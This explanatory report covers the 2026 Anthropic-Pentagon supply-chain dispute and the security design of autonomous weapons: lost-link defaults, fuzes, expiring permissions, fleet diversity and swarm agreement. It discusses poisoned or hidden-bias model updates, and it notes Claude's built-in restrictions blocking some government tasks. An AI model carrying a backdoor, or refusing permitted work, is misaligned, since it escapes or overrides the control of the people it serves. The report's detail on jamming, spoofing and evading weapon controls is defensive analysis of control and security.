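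A dispute over supplier control reached the American courts in 2026. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's terms for military customers prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to require "any lawful use" in every AI contract. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

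On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which excluded it from supplying national security systems. Emil Michael, an under secretary, had written that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. The designation was based on two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. According to its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), nobody disputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The company can't see what users type either. Each new version is a separate model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a poisoned new version.

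Judge Rita Lin replied that many defence suppliers could try to hide unwanted functions in an update. The law at issue covers an "adversary" who might commit sabotage, and she held that a company does not become one by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its use. The majority pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. In one of those instances, according to the Californian court, a health agency had been using the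 commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the appeals court it has no back door or remote kill switch. The judges answered that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old version forever. They held that the company's motives don't matter under this law. They also had "no quarrel" with the California decision under the narrower law, so both rulings can stand. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law to cover deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's honest enforcement of its terms.

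On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), published on 20 November, said the full court would probably rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

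The two courts disagree more about the law than about the technology. Both accept that a supplier can influence the next version of its model. Judge Lin noted that the government had not explained why its own tests would miss a hidden bias. Lamerton and Roger's experiment suggests that outside tests can miss such a bias, so the Pentagon's concern is technically sound. But the concern applies equally to any company that replaces Anthropic, and the government offered no evidence that Anthropic intended sabotage. A restriction that a supplier announces in its contract is also much easier to test for than a secret one.

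### When a supplier can refuse

AFPI, an American policy institute that filed the only brief supporting the government in the appeals court, argues that no company should hold a private veto over lawful military operations. It considers a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology an operational risk even if the supplier means no harm, because a commander who discovers during a battle that the software won't carry out an order has no time to renegotiate the contract.

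Forethought wants developers to put rules against helping with coups into their models and into the terms of service for government contracts. If machines have replaced the soldiers who could refuse to fire on a crowd, the model may be the only thing left that can refuse. But Forethought also names the leaders of AI companies among the people most likely to attempt a coup. An executive who can make the weapons refuse an unlawful order might also be able to make them refuse a lawful one, perhaps during someone else's coup attempt.

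Anthropic's contract was a weak check on an unlawful commander. The California court found that the company could not enforce its usage policy by technical means or directly observe how the Pentagon used Claude, so a secret violation would probably have gone unnoticed. Restrictions trained into the model are harder to evade, but the appeals court treated them as part of the risk. Judge Henderson warned that Anthropic's successor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by the technology trade association CCIA, describes the law as potentially coercive under the majority's reading. If suppliers respond by dropping their restrictions, an unlawful commander will meet fewer refusals.

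The supplier and the army could keep the refusals without giving the supplier a veto by agreeing on them openly before delivery and letting neither side change them alone. The weapon could store these refusal rules separately from the rest of its software. Any change to the rules or to the core that enforces them would need signatures from the supplier, the army and a body that the legislature appoints. Ordinary repairs would need only two of the three signatures, so the supplier could not block them by refusing to sign.

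A president could not then delete a rule without the other two signers, and the maker could not secretly add one. The arrangement works for limits that the core can check by itself, such as a ban on attacks inside the capital. A ban on firing at protesters is different because the weapon must first recognise protesters. It does this using a model that the maker trains and that the other two signers can't yet fully inspect.

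## What a weapon does when contact or trust is lost

An autonomous weapon can lose its radio link during a mission, or detect that its software has changed or that its position sensors disagree. Its operators may then be unable to tell it what to do next, so its designers have to decide in advance how it will respond, balancing two conflicting demands.

### Always and never

Nuclear planners have faced this conflict for over 70 years. A nuclear weapon must always work when a lawful authority orders its use, because an enemy who thought a surprise attack could prevent retaliation would have a reason to strike first. It must also never go off by accident or on an unauthorised order. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the always/never dilemma in his testimony to a US Senate committee, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017).

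Measures that help meet one demand can make the other harder to meet. If junior commanders may launch on their own authority, an enemy can't prevent retaliation by killing the president, but a confused or disloyal officer might start a war. Feaver also distinguishes weapons that fail safe from those that "fail impotent", meaning they don't work when their owner needs them.

Jamming makes it especially hard to decide what an autonomous weapon should do when it loses contact. The United States spends heavily to ensure that orders reach its nuclear forces, whereas a small drone may have only one radio. If the drone stops when it loses contact, anyone with a strong enough jammer can stop it. If it carries on, its controller can't recall it, even after discovering that someone has tampered with its mission.

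Several recent weapons keep operating after they lose contact. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the drones that Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in June 2025. Operators selected the final targets, but the drones could adjust their course and complete the attack after losing the signal. Russia's V2U drone can reportedly choose its own targets without a link. This is riskier than finishing an attack on a target the operator chose, which can do only the damage the operator already accepted.

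The Department of Defense's 2012 policy distinguished between these two behaviours. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform lost contact, any attack had to be on a target that an authorised operator had already selected. The current version of the policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), no longer contains that rule, but it still defines semi-autonomous weapons as ones intended to attack only what an operator has selected. A weapon designed to pick new targets when its link fails would therefore count as autonomous and would usually need approval from senior officials.

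### Six responses to a lost link

An enemy who knows how a weapon responds to lost contact can trigger the response on purpose, usually by jamming.

| Response | When it suits the controller | What an attacker gains by triggering it |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | An operator has already approved the target | The controller can't recall a weapon that the attacker has misdirected |
| Loiter | Contact will probably return soon | The weapon uses up its fuel in a predictable place |
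| Return | The weapon is expensive and reusable | The weapon leaves the fight and may reveal its base |
| Land | The weapon can't get home safely | A nearly intact weapon, with its software and keys |
| Disarm | An unwanted explosion is the main danger | The weapon can't attack, though it may still fly |
| Self-destruct | Capture would be worse than losing the weapon | The loss of the weapon, perhaps above a crowd |

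Returning home is especially risky if the attacker can also send false position signals. In the Iranian engineer's disputed account of the RQ-170 capture, jamming made the drone head for home, and spoofing changed the location it treated as home.

A designer can combine several responses so that a short interruption has little effect. For example, a drone that loses contact could continue for two minutes towards a target that an operator has approved. If it hasn't reached the target by then, it could disarm, climb to regain the signal and fly home after another five minutes. A hill that briefly blocked the radio would then not disrupt the mission, and an attacker would have to jam the signal for longer to make the drone abandon it.

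A weapon should respond faster to signs of tampering than to a lost link, which often has an innocent cause. If the trusted core finds that a program no longer has a valid signature, it should disarm the weapon until people have inspected it. The weapon should record incoming orders with bad signatures but otherwise ignore them, because anyone with a transmitter can send them. If ten forged orders were enough to disarm a drone, an attacker could stop it as effectively by forging orders as by jamming.

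No single default protects a government against every kind of coup. If weapons stop when they lose contact, plotters can keep loyal ones out of the fight by cutting their links, but if weapons continue, they could carry out a false mission that plotters have already loaded. An army could reduce the problem by giving different weapons different defaults. Weapons that attack people or buildings could disarm, while a system that only shoots down incoming missiles could keep working, since it would do little for someone trying to seize a parliament.

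### Safety devices that software cannot override

Disarming by software is useless if an intruder controls the software. Weapon designers have long used physical devices to stop an explosion even when the electronics fail, though mainly to prevent accidents.

In a nuclear weapon, the danger is that a crash or fire sends stray electricity to the detonators. American designs use strong links and weak links to prevent this:

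1. A barrier around the firing circuits keeps stray electricity out.
2. The strong link, usually a motor-driven switch, is the only way through. It stays open until it receives a particular sequence of pulses. If the sequence has 24 pulses of two kinds, random noise has about one chance in 17 million of matching it.
3. A second strong link closes only after the weapon has moved as it would in an intended launch or drop.
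4. Weak links are parts that the weapon needs in order to fire and that break easily. A capacitor might fail at a temperature that the strong links can withstand, so a fire disables the weapon before it can damage the switches.

The pulse sequence is meant to prevent accidents and isn't secret, so an intruder who controlled the computer that sends it could close the first switch. Protection against thieves comes from permissive action links, the coded locks described earlier. The second switch is harder to close falsely if its motion sensor connects to it directly, because software can't give a parked bomb the motion of a falling one.

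Conventional weapons use a similar idea in the fuze, the device that arms and sets off the warhead. Until the First World War, most fuzes relied on one safety mechanism, and warheads tended to go off by accident. According to the US Army presentation *Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024), Second World War fuzes introduced the requirement to sense two independent physical conditions before arming. In a shell, these might be the acceleration of firing and the spin in flight. The current American standard allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that a fuze arms before launch.

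Two safety features that each fail once in 1,000 times meet that limit together, because 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 is one in a million. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, but one fire could destroy both features. Redington also explains that when software is too complex to analyse, engineers assume it will fail every time and show that an independent physical barrier meets the limit alone. The same assumption works for security, because a fuze that is safe when its software always gives the wrong answer is also safe when an intruder chooses the answer, as long as the intruder can't affect the barrier.

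Designers therefore have to keep the barrier separate from the weapon's other computers. Janow (2012), in *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F*, described the rules planned for the standard's next revision, published in 2017. Under those rules, designers would have to isolate the safety features from the munition's other processes. Any component they couldn't isolate, including software, would count as part of the fuze and have to meet the same standard.

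*Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I* (Lalbahadur, 2018), an Army quiz for fuze designers, includes a design that breaks this principle. The guidance computer signals to the fuze that it has measured an acceleration of ten times gravity for eight seconds. According to the quiz, this is an invalid arming condition, presumably because the fuze doesn't measure the acceleration itself. An intruder in the guidance computer could send the same signal while the weapon sat in a warehouse.

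These devices protect the people who store and launch a weapon much better than the people it might attack later. After a normal launch, the fuze has sensed the conditions required for arming, so anyone who takes over the steering has a live warhead. A small quadcopter is harder still to protect, because its gentle take-off may produce sensor readings much like those of a soldier lifting it. An autonomous weapon therefore needs a fuze that also requires a continuous arming signal from the trusted core and disarms when the signal stops.

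The fuze can also lose its ability to fire over time. The Department of Defense's older *MIL-STD-1316E* required electrically fired fuzes to discharge their firing energy within 30 minutes of the end of their arming life, or of a failure. The planned revision replaced that limit with a period as short as practical. If a capacitor holds the energy and loses half of it every two minutes, about a thousandth is left after 20 minutes. Software can't prevent the leak, but the designers must also stop an intruder from recharging the capacitor.

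### Permission that expires

Expiry can also apply to the permission to attack. The controller signs an order that names an area and a deadline, and the core disarms the weapon when it leaves the area or the deadline passes. American policy already has a similar requirement that weapons complete attacks within the time and area their commanders intend, and otherwise stop or request operator input. A weapon that has lost contact can't reach an operator, so it has to stop. The requirement to limit the area was new in 2023. According to *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023), it means that the Department of Defense can't field autonomous weapons without limits on time and geography.

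Suppose an intruder takes over the steering of a drone that flies at 100 km/h and has 20 minutes of permission left. The core still enforces the deadline, but the drone can travel 33 km with a live warhead before then. The table shows what changes if only ten minutes are left.

| | 20 minutes left | 10 minutes left |
|---|---|---|
| Farthest point the intruder can attack | 33 km | 17 km |
| Area within reach | About 3,500 km² | About 870 km² |
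| Time the lawful user has to search at a site 15 km away | 11 minutes | 1 minute |

Halving the time cuts the area at risk to a quarter, but it leaves almost no time to search. The user also can't attack anything more than 17 km away without renewing the permission. Renewals by radio would solve this in peacetime, but in a war each one gives the enemy a transmission to locate, and jamming can block it, as it can block the short-lived certificates described earlier.

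A tight area limit hampers the user less. If the order covers a square five kilometres on each side, the intruder can attack only within those 25 km², less than 1% of the area that the 20-minute deadline alone would allow. This works well for a known battlefield but badly for a search for vehicles that could be anywhere.

Soldiers may also work around limits that hinder them. Feaver describes a "paradox of control" in nuclear forces, in which tighter restrictions give subordinates more reason to invent workarounds that their superiors may not know about. A drone unit whose permissions kept expiring might routinely request the largest area and the longest deadline, and the limits would then offer little protection.

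Expiry also depends on a clock that an attacker can't change. For a short mission, the core can count the seconds since launch. An ordinary quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million would be off by only 0.024 seconds after 20 minutes, so the core doesn't need outside time signals. The core must treat its permission as expired after any restart, because otherwise an intruder could reset the count by briefly cutting the power.

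Position is harder to track, because the core can't rely on satellite signals that an enemy may have faked. At the drift rate given earlier for weapons without satellite navigation, about 2 km per 100 km flown, a drone could be about 670 metres off after 33 km. To be sure of staying inside a square five kilometres on a side, it would have to keep that far from every edge, so the controller would give up almost half of the approved area to protect against spoofing.

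### Stopping a weapon early

If a permission lasts 20 minutes and the controller discovers a mistake after two, waiting for the permission to expire could be disastrous. A stop order can end the mission at once, but the weapon must check that the order is genuine, because the enemy could send one too. A Ukrainian unit says it sent Russian drones false reconnect commands, which worked roughly like forged stop orders.

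A stop order can be simple to authenticate. Before the mission, the controller picks a random 16-byte code, puts it through a one-way function and loads only the result into the weapons. To stop them, the control station broadcasts the code. Each weapon puts it through the same function and stops if the result matches the stored one. Someone who takes apart a captured weapon can find the stored result but can't work out the code from it. On the slow radio link in the earlier example, the station could repeat the code 75 times a second to give it a better chance of getting through interference. The controller needs a new code for each mission because anyone can record the old one once the station has sent it.

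An order to stop a single drone can require fewer approvals than an order to fire, because a mistaken stop usually does less harm. The drone should respond to a stop order by disarming and flying to a safe landing place, since switching off its motors could drop it on someone. Restarting it should require the same approvals as a new mission.

American policy requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a weapon that behaves in unintended ways. For operator-supervised weapons, they must be able to do so "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Scharre notes that the older policy let the army skip a special review for certain defensive weapons only if people were with them, so that someone could shut a faulty one down by hand. The 2023 policy lets some of these weapons operate over a network without anyone nearby. That makes them more useful, but the stop order then depends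 on a link that an attacker may be jamming. Permission that expires unless renewed still works in that case, because the weapon stops when it doesn't receive a message.

### Damage before people can intervene

To decide how short a permission should be, an army needs to estimate how much harm a weapon could do before it stops. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, calls this the weapon's damage potential. It depends on the size of the warhead, the kind of target, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can go, and how long people need to correct it.

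Scharre compares weapons that could use the same sensor to find enemy radars. HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely radar. The Israeli Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, and its operators may be unable to recall it. If the sensor mistook a civilian radar for an enemy one, a Harpy would have far more opportunity than a HARM to find it. Each Harpy can attack only once, but a reusable drone with several missiles could attack one wrong target after another.

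Suppose such a drone carries eight missiles and fires one every two minutes. If a supervisor stops it three minutes after the first wrong attack, it has fired two. If the supervisor can't reach it but its permission expires after nine minutes, it has fired five. Without either limit, it fires all eight. A cap of two attacks per order would also stop it after two missiles, even under jamming, but a lawful user would then need a new order after every two targets.

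The estimate can include the supervisor's reaction time for an accident but should not for a hijacking, because a competent attacker will try to block the supervisor's messages. The army should assume a hijacked weapon keeps attacking until it reaches a limit the attacker can't change, such as its ammunition supply or a deadline the core enforces.

Damage potential counts only what a weapon does wrongly, so a weapon that never fires gets a perfect score. But failing to fire can also cause severe harm, for example when a defensive system lets a missile through to a city. The Department of Defense says that minimising failures doesn't mean reducing the risk as far as possible "by never engaging targets". An army has to estimate both kinds of harm, and the estimates will differ between an interceptor and a drone that hunts people.

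### When silence grants authority

The Soviet Union built a system in which losing contact could give people more authority to attack. Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, entered service in January 1985 to ensure retaliation even if a nuclear strike killed the country's leaders. According to Valery Yarynich, one of its developers, it worked like this:

1. In a crisis, a senior official switched the system on.
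2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
3. If they seemed to detect one, the system checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked.
4. If the links worked and some time passed without further signs of attack, probably 15 minutes to an hour, the system shut down.
5. If the links were dead, it gave launch authority to the officers on duty in a deep bunker.

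Those officers could launch command rockets, which would broadcast launch orders to the remaining missiles. Accounts conflict about how automatic the system was. Some former Soviet officials described a version that would launch without a human decision, while others said the leadership had rejected it as too dangerous. Newer accounts generally say the officers were part of the system. Feaver says it has also been possible for decades to take people out of the American launch sequence, but that every generation of strategic leaders understood this would be "foolhardy in the extreme".

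Perimeter also had an advantage for the "never" side. A leader who received an uncertain warning of attack could switch it on and wait, knowing retaliation would still be possible if the warning was real. Jamming alone wouldn't have triggered it, because the sensors had to detect a nuclear explosion first.

An army that fears losing its headquarters might want a similar rule for autonomous weapons, such as permission to attack a wider area if the capital comes under fire and the command link goes silent. Conventional explosions are much easier to stage than nuclear ones, and a coup could meet both conditions without deception. Plotters who bombed the defence ministry and cut its communications would lift the limits that lawful commanders had set on the weapons.

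## Keeping one flaw from taking a whole fleet

A 20-minute deadline limits the damage one hijacked drone can do. But if an attacker hijacks 10,000 drones at once, 20 minutes may be long enough to destroy a government. An army therefore also has to limit how many weapons a single intrusion can reach.

### How one intrusion becomes many

One intrusion can compromise a whole fleet because its weapons share software, keys or a control server. An attack that works on one drone will probably work on every other drone with the same software. The more weapons depend on one key or server, the more an attacker gains by compromising it.

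An outsider who exploits a flaw or key shared by a whole fleet would normally still need transmitters near all the drones, but may not if the drones exchange data. If the flaw is in the code that reads messages from other drones, a hijacked drone can attack its neighbours, which can then attack theirs. If each hijacked drone took over one more every minute, the number hijacked would double every minute, and an attacker who started with one drone could take over a fleet of 10,000 in about 14 minutes.

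### A simple model of software diversity

Armies can reduce the danger of a shared flaw by buying several designs from different teams, so that a flaw in one is less likely to exist in the others. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking any one design, since nobody knows the real figure. The table compares a single-design fleet with one divided equally among five designs, assuming for now that breaking one design doesn't change the attacker's chance of breaking another.

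| Share of the fleet the attacker needs | Chance with one design | Chance with five designs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 41% |
| 40% | 10% | 8.1% |
| 60% | 10% | 0.9% |
| 100% | 10% | 0.001% |

On average, both fleets lose 10% of their weapons, but diversity makes a total loss very unlikely and a partial loss much more likely. Using five designs cuts the risk of a takeover by more than 90% if the attacker needs most of the fleet, but quadruples it if a fifth is enough, because the attacker has five chances to find a weak design.

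The model also assumes that the attacker can work on all five designs as thoroughly as on one. An attacker with a fixed number of experts would have to divide them among the designs. If that reduced the chance of breaking each design to 2%, the chance of breaking at least one would be about 10%, the same as for a fleet with a single design. This limit matters less as AI makes it easier to search for flaws in many programs at once.

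The defenders have to divide their effort too, among five sets of tests and repairs, which may leave each design weaker. But the chance of breaking each of the five designs would have to rise from 10% to about 25% before the attacker was as likely to get at least 60% of the diverse fleet as of the single-design fleet.

### Whether the remaining weapons could resist

Tom Davidson suggested that a tenth of the machines could carry out a coup while the rest did nothing. If so, an attacker who broke one design out of five would have twice as many weapons as they needed, and diversity would make a coup easier.

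If the other four designs fight back, the attacker faces four weapons for every one they control. But a loyal weapon can resist only if its lawful commander is alive and able to reach it, it is near the fighting, and it can tell a hijacked drone from a loyal one of the same model. It also needs permission to fire there, and the limits that stop plotters from attacking the capital would also stop loyal weapons from defending it.

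Interceptors, which shoot down other drones, are the easiest weapons to prepare for use against a hijacked fleet. An army could give them standing permission to destroy any drone that enters the airspace over the capital without a current authorisation. The interceptors should not share software or keys with the attack drones, or the same flaw might disable the interceptors.

If all the weapons around the capital share one design, an attacker who breaks that design controls all of them, however diverse the national fleet is. If the army mixed its designs at every base, the attacker would control only about a fifth of the weapons at each one. Mixing complicates repairs and the supply of spare parts, so an army might do it only around the capital.

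### Separately written programs fail together

The calculation for five designs assumes that they fail independently. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes the best-known test of that assumption. The test used 27 versions of a simple anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Students at two American universities wrote the versions from the same specification and were told not to discuss the program with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment began.

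The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six versions never failed, and even the worst failed in only about 1% of cases. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, whereas the paper's figures imply about 126 if failures had been independent. Eight versions failed together in two of the cases.

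About half of the faults involved more than one program, and programmers at different universities made the same mistakes. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people who work separately make mistakes in the same places.

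The experiment covered one problem, and the longest program had only 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded only that multiple versions may add less reliability than the theory predicts, not that they are useless. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

An army could not show by testing that its own designs fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish this for software that must almost never fail. Random tests are even less informative about an attacker, who looks for the rare inputs on which several designs fail.

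Even a small amount of sharing between designs greatly reduces the benefit of having several. Suppose each design still has a 10% chance of being compromised, but half of that comes from a flaw common to all five, such as a bug in a library they all use. The chance that the attacker gets at least 60% of the fleet rises from 0.9% to 5.1%. Using five designs instead of one then cuts that chance by about half, rather than by a factor of about twelve.

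### Shared errors in AI-written code

AI has made it cheap to write many versions of a program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of the students. It combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 combinations produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. In the next million tests, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if they had failed independently.

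Most of the failing programs made the same geometrical mistake. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Programs written by different companies' agents and in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs.

Grouping the programs in threes and taking the majority answer reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times. Voting removed the errors that only one program in a group made, but not the errors that two members shared, which are the ones an attacker would look for.

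Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern in 224 programming problems. Majority voting among three or five programs gave less than half the improvement expected if failures were independent, and less than 30% when all the programs came from the same model. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made hardly any difference. The programs' failures were also more alike on extreme inputs, which attackers often try, such as the largest number a problem allowed. The problems were small, and many of the 12 models were old or small, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

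These results give some support to Forethought's concern about relying on one company's AI to design weapons. Forethought recommends that governments use AI systems from several independent projects to develop military AI, mainly to reduce the risk of secret loyalties. This should also reduce shared flaws, but only partly, so an army should not count a second supplier's design as fully independent.

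### One strong core or several weaker ones

Diversity conflicts with putting the same verified core into every weapon. Suppose verification reduces the chance of breaking that core to 1%, and the alternative is five independent designs, each used in a fifth of the fleet and each with a 10% chance of being broken. An attacker who needs 60% of the fleet has about a 1% chance either way. An attacker who needs only 20% has a 1% chance against the shared core and a 41% chance against the five designs. One very good core therefore seems better than several ordinary ones, although a mistake in its specification would expose every weapon.

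A designer can also put two different cores in each weapon and arm the warhead only if both agree, so that an attacker must break both. If each core has a 10% chance of being broken and the two fail independently, the chance that both are broken is 1%. If half of each core's risk comes from a shared flaw, the chance is about 5%.

Knight and Leveson describe civilian systems that already worked this way. The Airbus A310 had two programs for its wing flaps and disconnected the system if they disagreed. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its programs disagreed. A weapon could disarm in the same situation, but an attacker who broke only one core could then disable the weapon by making the two cores disagree.

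### Agreement when some machines are compromised

Weapons in a group could also check each other. For example, each drone could compare an order with what the others report receiving before acting on it. But a hijacked drone can send different reports to different neighbours.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, poses a problem about generals, some of them traitors, who communicate by messenger. A commander sends an order to the other generals. All the loyal ones must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one the commander sent.

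Three generals can't do this if one may be a traitor and the messages carry no signatures. Suppose drone A gives the order and drones B and C compare what they received:

1. A is honest and sends "attack" to both. C is hijacked and tells B that it received "retreat". B has to attack, because A is honest.
2. A is hijacked and sends "attack" to B and "retreat" to C. C honestly tells B that it received "retreat".
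3. B receives the same messages in both cases, so it must attack in both. By the same reasoning, C must always follow what A sends it directly. In the second case, therefore, B attacks and C retreats.

A fourth drone, D, solves the problem. B, C and D send each other the order they received from A, and each follows the majority. If only D is hijacked and A orders an attack, B receives "attack" from A and C. D may send "retreat", but B still attacks. If only A is hijacked, the other three relay its messages accurately, so they all have the same three messages and reach the same decision.

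To guarantee agreement, a fleet generally needs more than three times as many drones in total as hijacked ones, so a fleet of 1,000 can tolerate up to 333 hijacked drones. Software diversity can keep an attack under that limit. If the fleet is split equally among five software designs, an attacker who breaks one design hijacks 20% of the drones, and the rest can still agree. Agreement is no longer guaranteed if the attacker breaks two designs, because 40% of the drones are then hijacked.

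Digital signatures remove this limit. If A signs its orders, C can't forge one from A. If A signs two contradictory orders, B and C can compare them and know that A is a traitor. Loyal machines can then agree no matter how many traitors there are, as long as they can reach each other without relaying messages through a traitor. Jamming can break that condition, and the method also fails if an attacker has stolen a loyal machine's key.

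Agreement doesn't make an order lawful. Lamport and colleagues point out that their method guarantees only that all working processors use the same input, which may be meaningless. If a plotter signs an order with a stolen command key, every uncompromised drone will confirm that it received the same validly signed order and carry it out. Reliable agreement would help the plotter, because no part of the fleet would miss the order.

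### Experiments with robot swarms

Agreement among machines is more useful for facts that no signature can prove, such as what the drones observe or which drone has begun to behave strangely. *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023) tested this with 24 small wheeled robots that estimated what share of a floor was white. The true answer was 25%, but up to nine robots always reported 0%.

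Each robot had to spend digital tokens to send a report and earned tokens if its report was close to the group's estimate. Robots that sent false reports eventually ran out of tokens and could no longer report. The robots kept the token accounts on a blockchain, a shared record that no single robot could alter. Even with nine robots sending false reports, the group's median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points.

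Those attackers were easy to detect because they all kept giving the same wrong answer. Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) simulated a more careful attack in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*. The method accepted any report within 10 percentage points of the current estimate, so their attackers reported nine points below it and gradually dragged the estimate towards zero. The method also failed when half of the robots were compromised at the start. Once the estimate was near zero, the method rejected honest reports of 25%, and adding more honest robots didn't help.

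Zakir and colleagues instead let the robots vote to expel suspect members. Each robot judges the others by its own private rule, so attackers can't tell exactly which behaviour will get them caught, and newcomers have to send several acceptable reports before they can vote. This kept the number of compromised robots within limits, but the robots also expelled some uncompromised members. Against the careful attackers, about a third of the swarm remained compromised. Expulsion would be dangerous in a weapon fleet, because an attacker who controlled most of the votes could expel the uncompromised weapons.

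In *Swarm Oracle*, Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested a stricter method that requires a two-thirds quorum. Twelve real robots had to agree on the colour of a landmark while up to four of them attacked the process. In 200 trials they never agreed on a false answer. Each of 400 longer simulations included four attackers, who gained control in five of them.

Agreement also took longer as the number of attackers grew. One or two attackers added less than 50% to the time, but three or four added much more, partly because they could block the view of the landmark. In the simulations, the first agreement took six minutes on average. That might be fast enough to decide whether to exclude a suspicious drone from future missions, but it is far too slow to decide whether to fire at an incoming missile.

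### Separate networks, separate keys and a cap

Dividing the fleet can also limit how far an intrusion spreads. If an army splits 10,000 drones into 50 groups of 200 and gives each group its own control server, radio network and command keys, an intruder in one server or a thief with one group's keys can command at most 200 drones, or 2% of the fleet.

The separation has to cover the people and equipment behind the servers too. If one administrator's password opens all 50 servers, or one maintenance laptop is used at every base, the groups are still connected. Sharing one key for signing software updates also connects them. Updating one group first and watching it for a few days would give the army a chance to notice a malicious update before it reached the others.

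Groups still need to exchange some information, such as the positions of enemy vehicles. They can do this through a simple program that passes on only short messages in a fixed format, never software or orders. This makes it harder for an attack to spread between groups, although false positions could still get through.

Separate networks don't help if one person lawfully commands all 50 groups. Forethought wants to rule this out but gives no figure for how many weapons one person may control. If a plotter might need only a tenth of the fleet, the cap has to be well below a tenth. With a cap of one group per commander, a plotter who needed 1,000 drones would have to win over five commanders. If each had an even chance of refusing or reporting the plot, all five would join about 3% of the time. The chance would be higher if the commanders shared a grievance, or if the plotter had appointed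 them.

A drone can't count how many others its commander controls, but it can enforce the cap on that number indirectly by accepting orders only from the commander of its own group. The body that issues the commanders' certificates has to make sure that nobody commands more than one group, and moving a drone to another group should require approval from someone outside both groups. Otherwise a commander could build up a larger force one transfer at a time.

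The cap should also depend on the type of weapon and its location. Two hundred drones on a distant border may not threaten the government, while 20 near the parliament could. An army could therefore use much smaller groups around the capital and assign neighbouring groups to commanders who answer to different superiors.

Dividing command authority among 50 groups does not stop an attacker who has found a flaw in software they all use, because that attacker doesn't need a commander's permission. Likewise, five different designs offer no protection if they all accept the same stolen key, so an army needs to divide both the software and the authority.

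The cap adds to the delays of shared authority, since an attack with 2,000 drones would need orders from ten commanders. If a commander dies, the group needs a successor quickly. Automatically giving the group to the nearest surviving commander would be fastest, but a plotter could then gain a second group by killing a colleague.

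## What security tests have found and what rules require

Armies rarely publish how well their weapons resist cyberattacks. The fullest public account is *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO's auditors read the reports of Pentagon teams that had tried to break into weapons between 2012 and 2017, mostly while the weapons were still in development.

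### American tests from 2012 to 2017

Nearly all the major weapons tested had flaws that an enemy could use to stop the weapon from completing its mission. The testers took full or partial control with fairly simple tools. In one test, two people needed an hour to gain access and a day to gain full control. Another team took over the operators' terminals, watched their screens live and could manipulate the system. A third team displayed a message telling the operators to insert two quarters to continue.

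Many of the flaws were basic. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several weapons contained commercial or open-source software that still had its default password, which testers looked up on the internet. One system had role-based access control but sent its internal messages unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read the administrator's password and log in with it.

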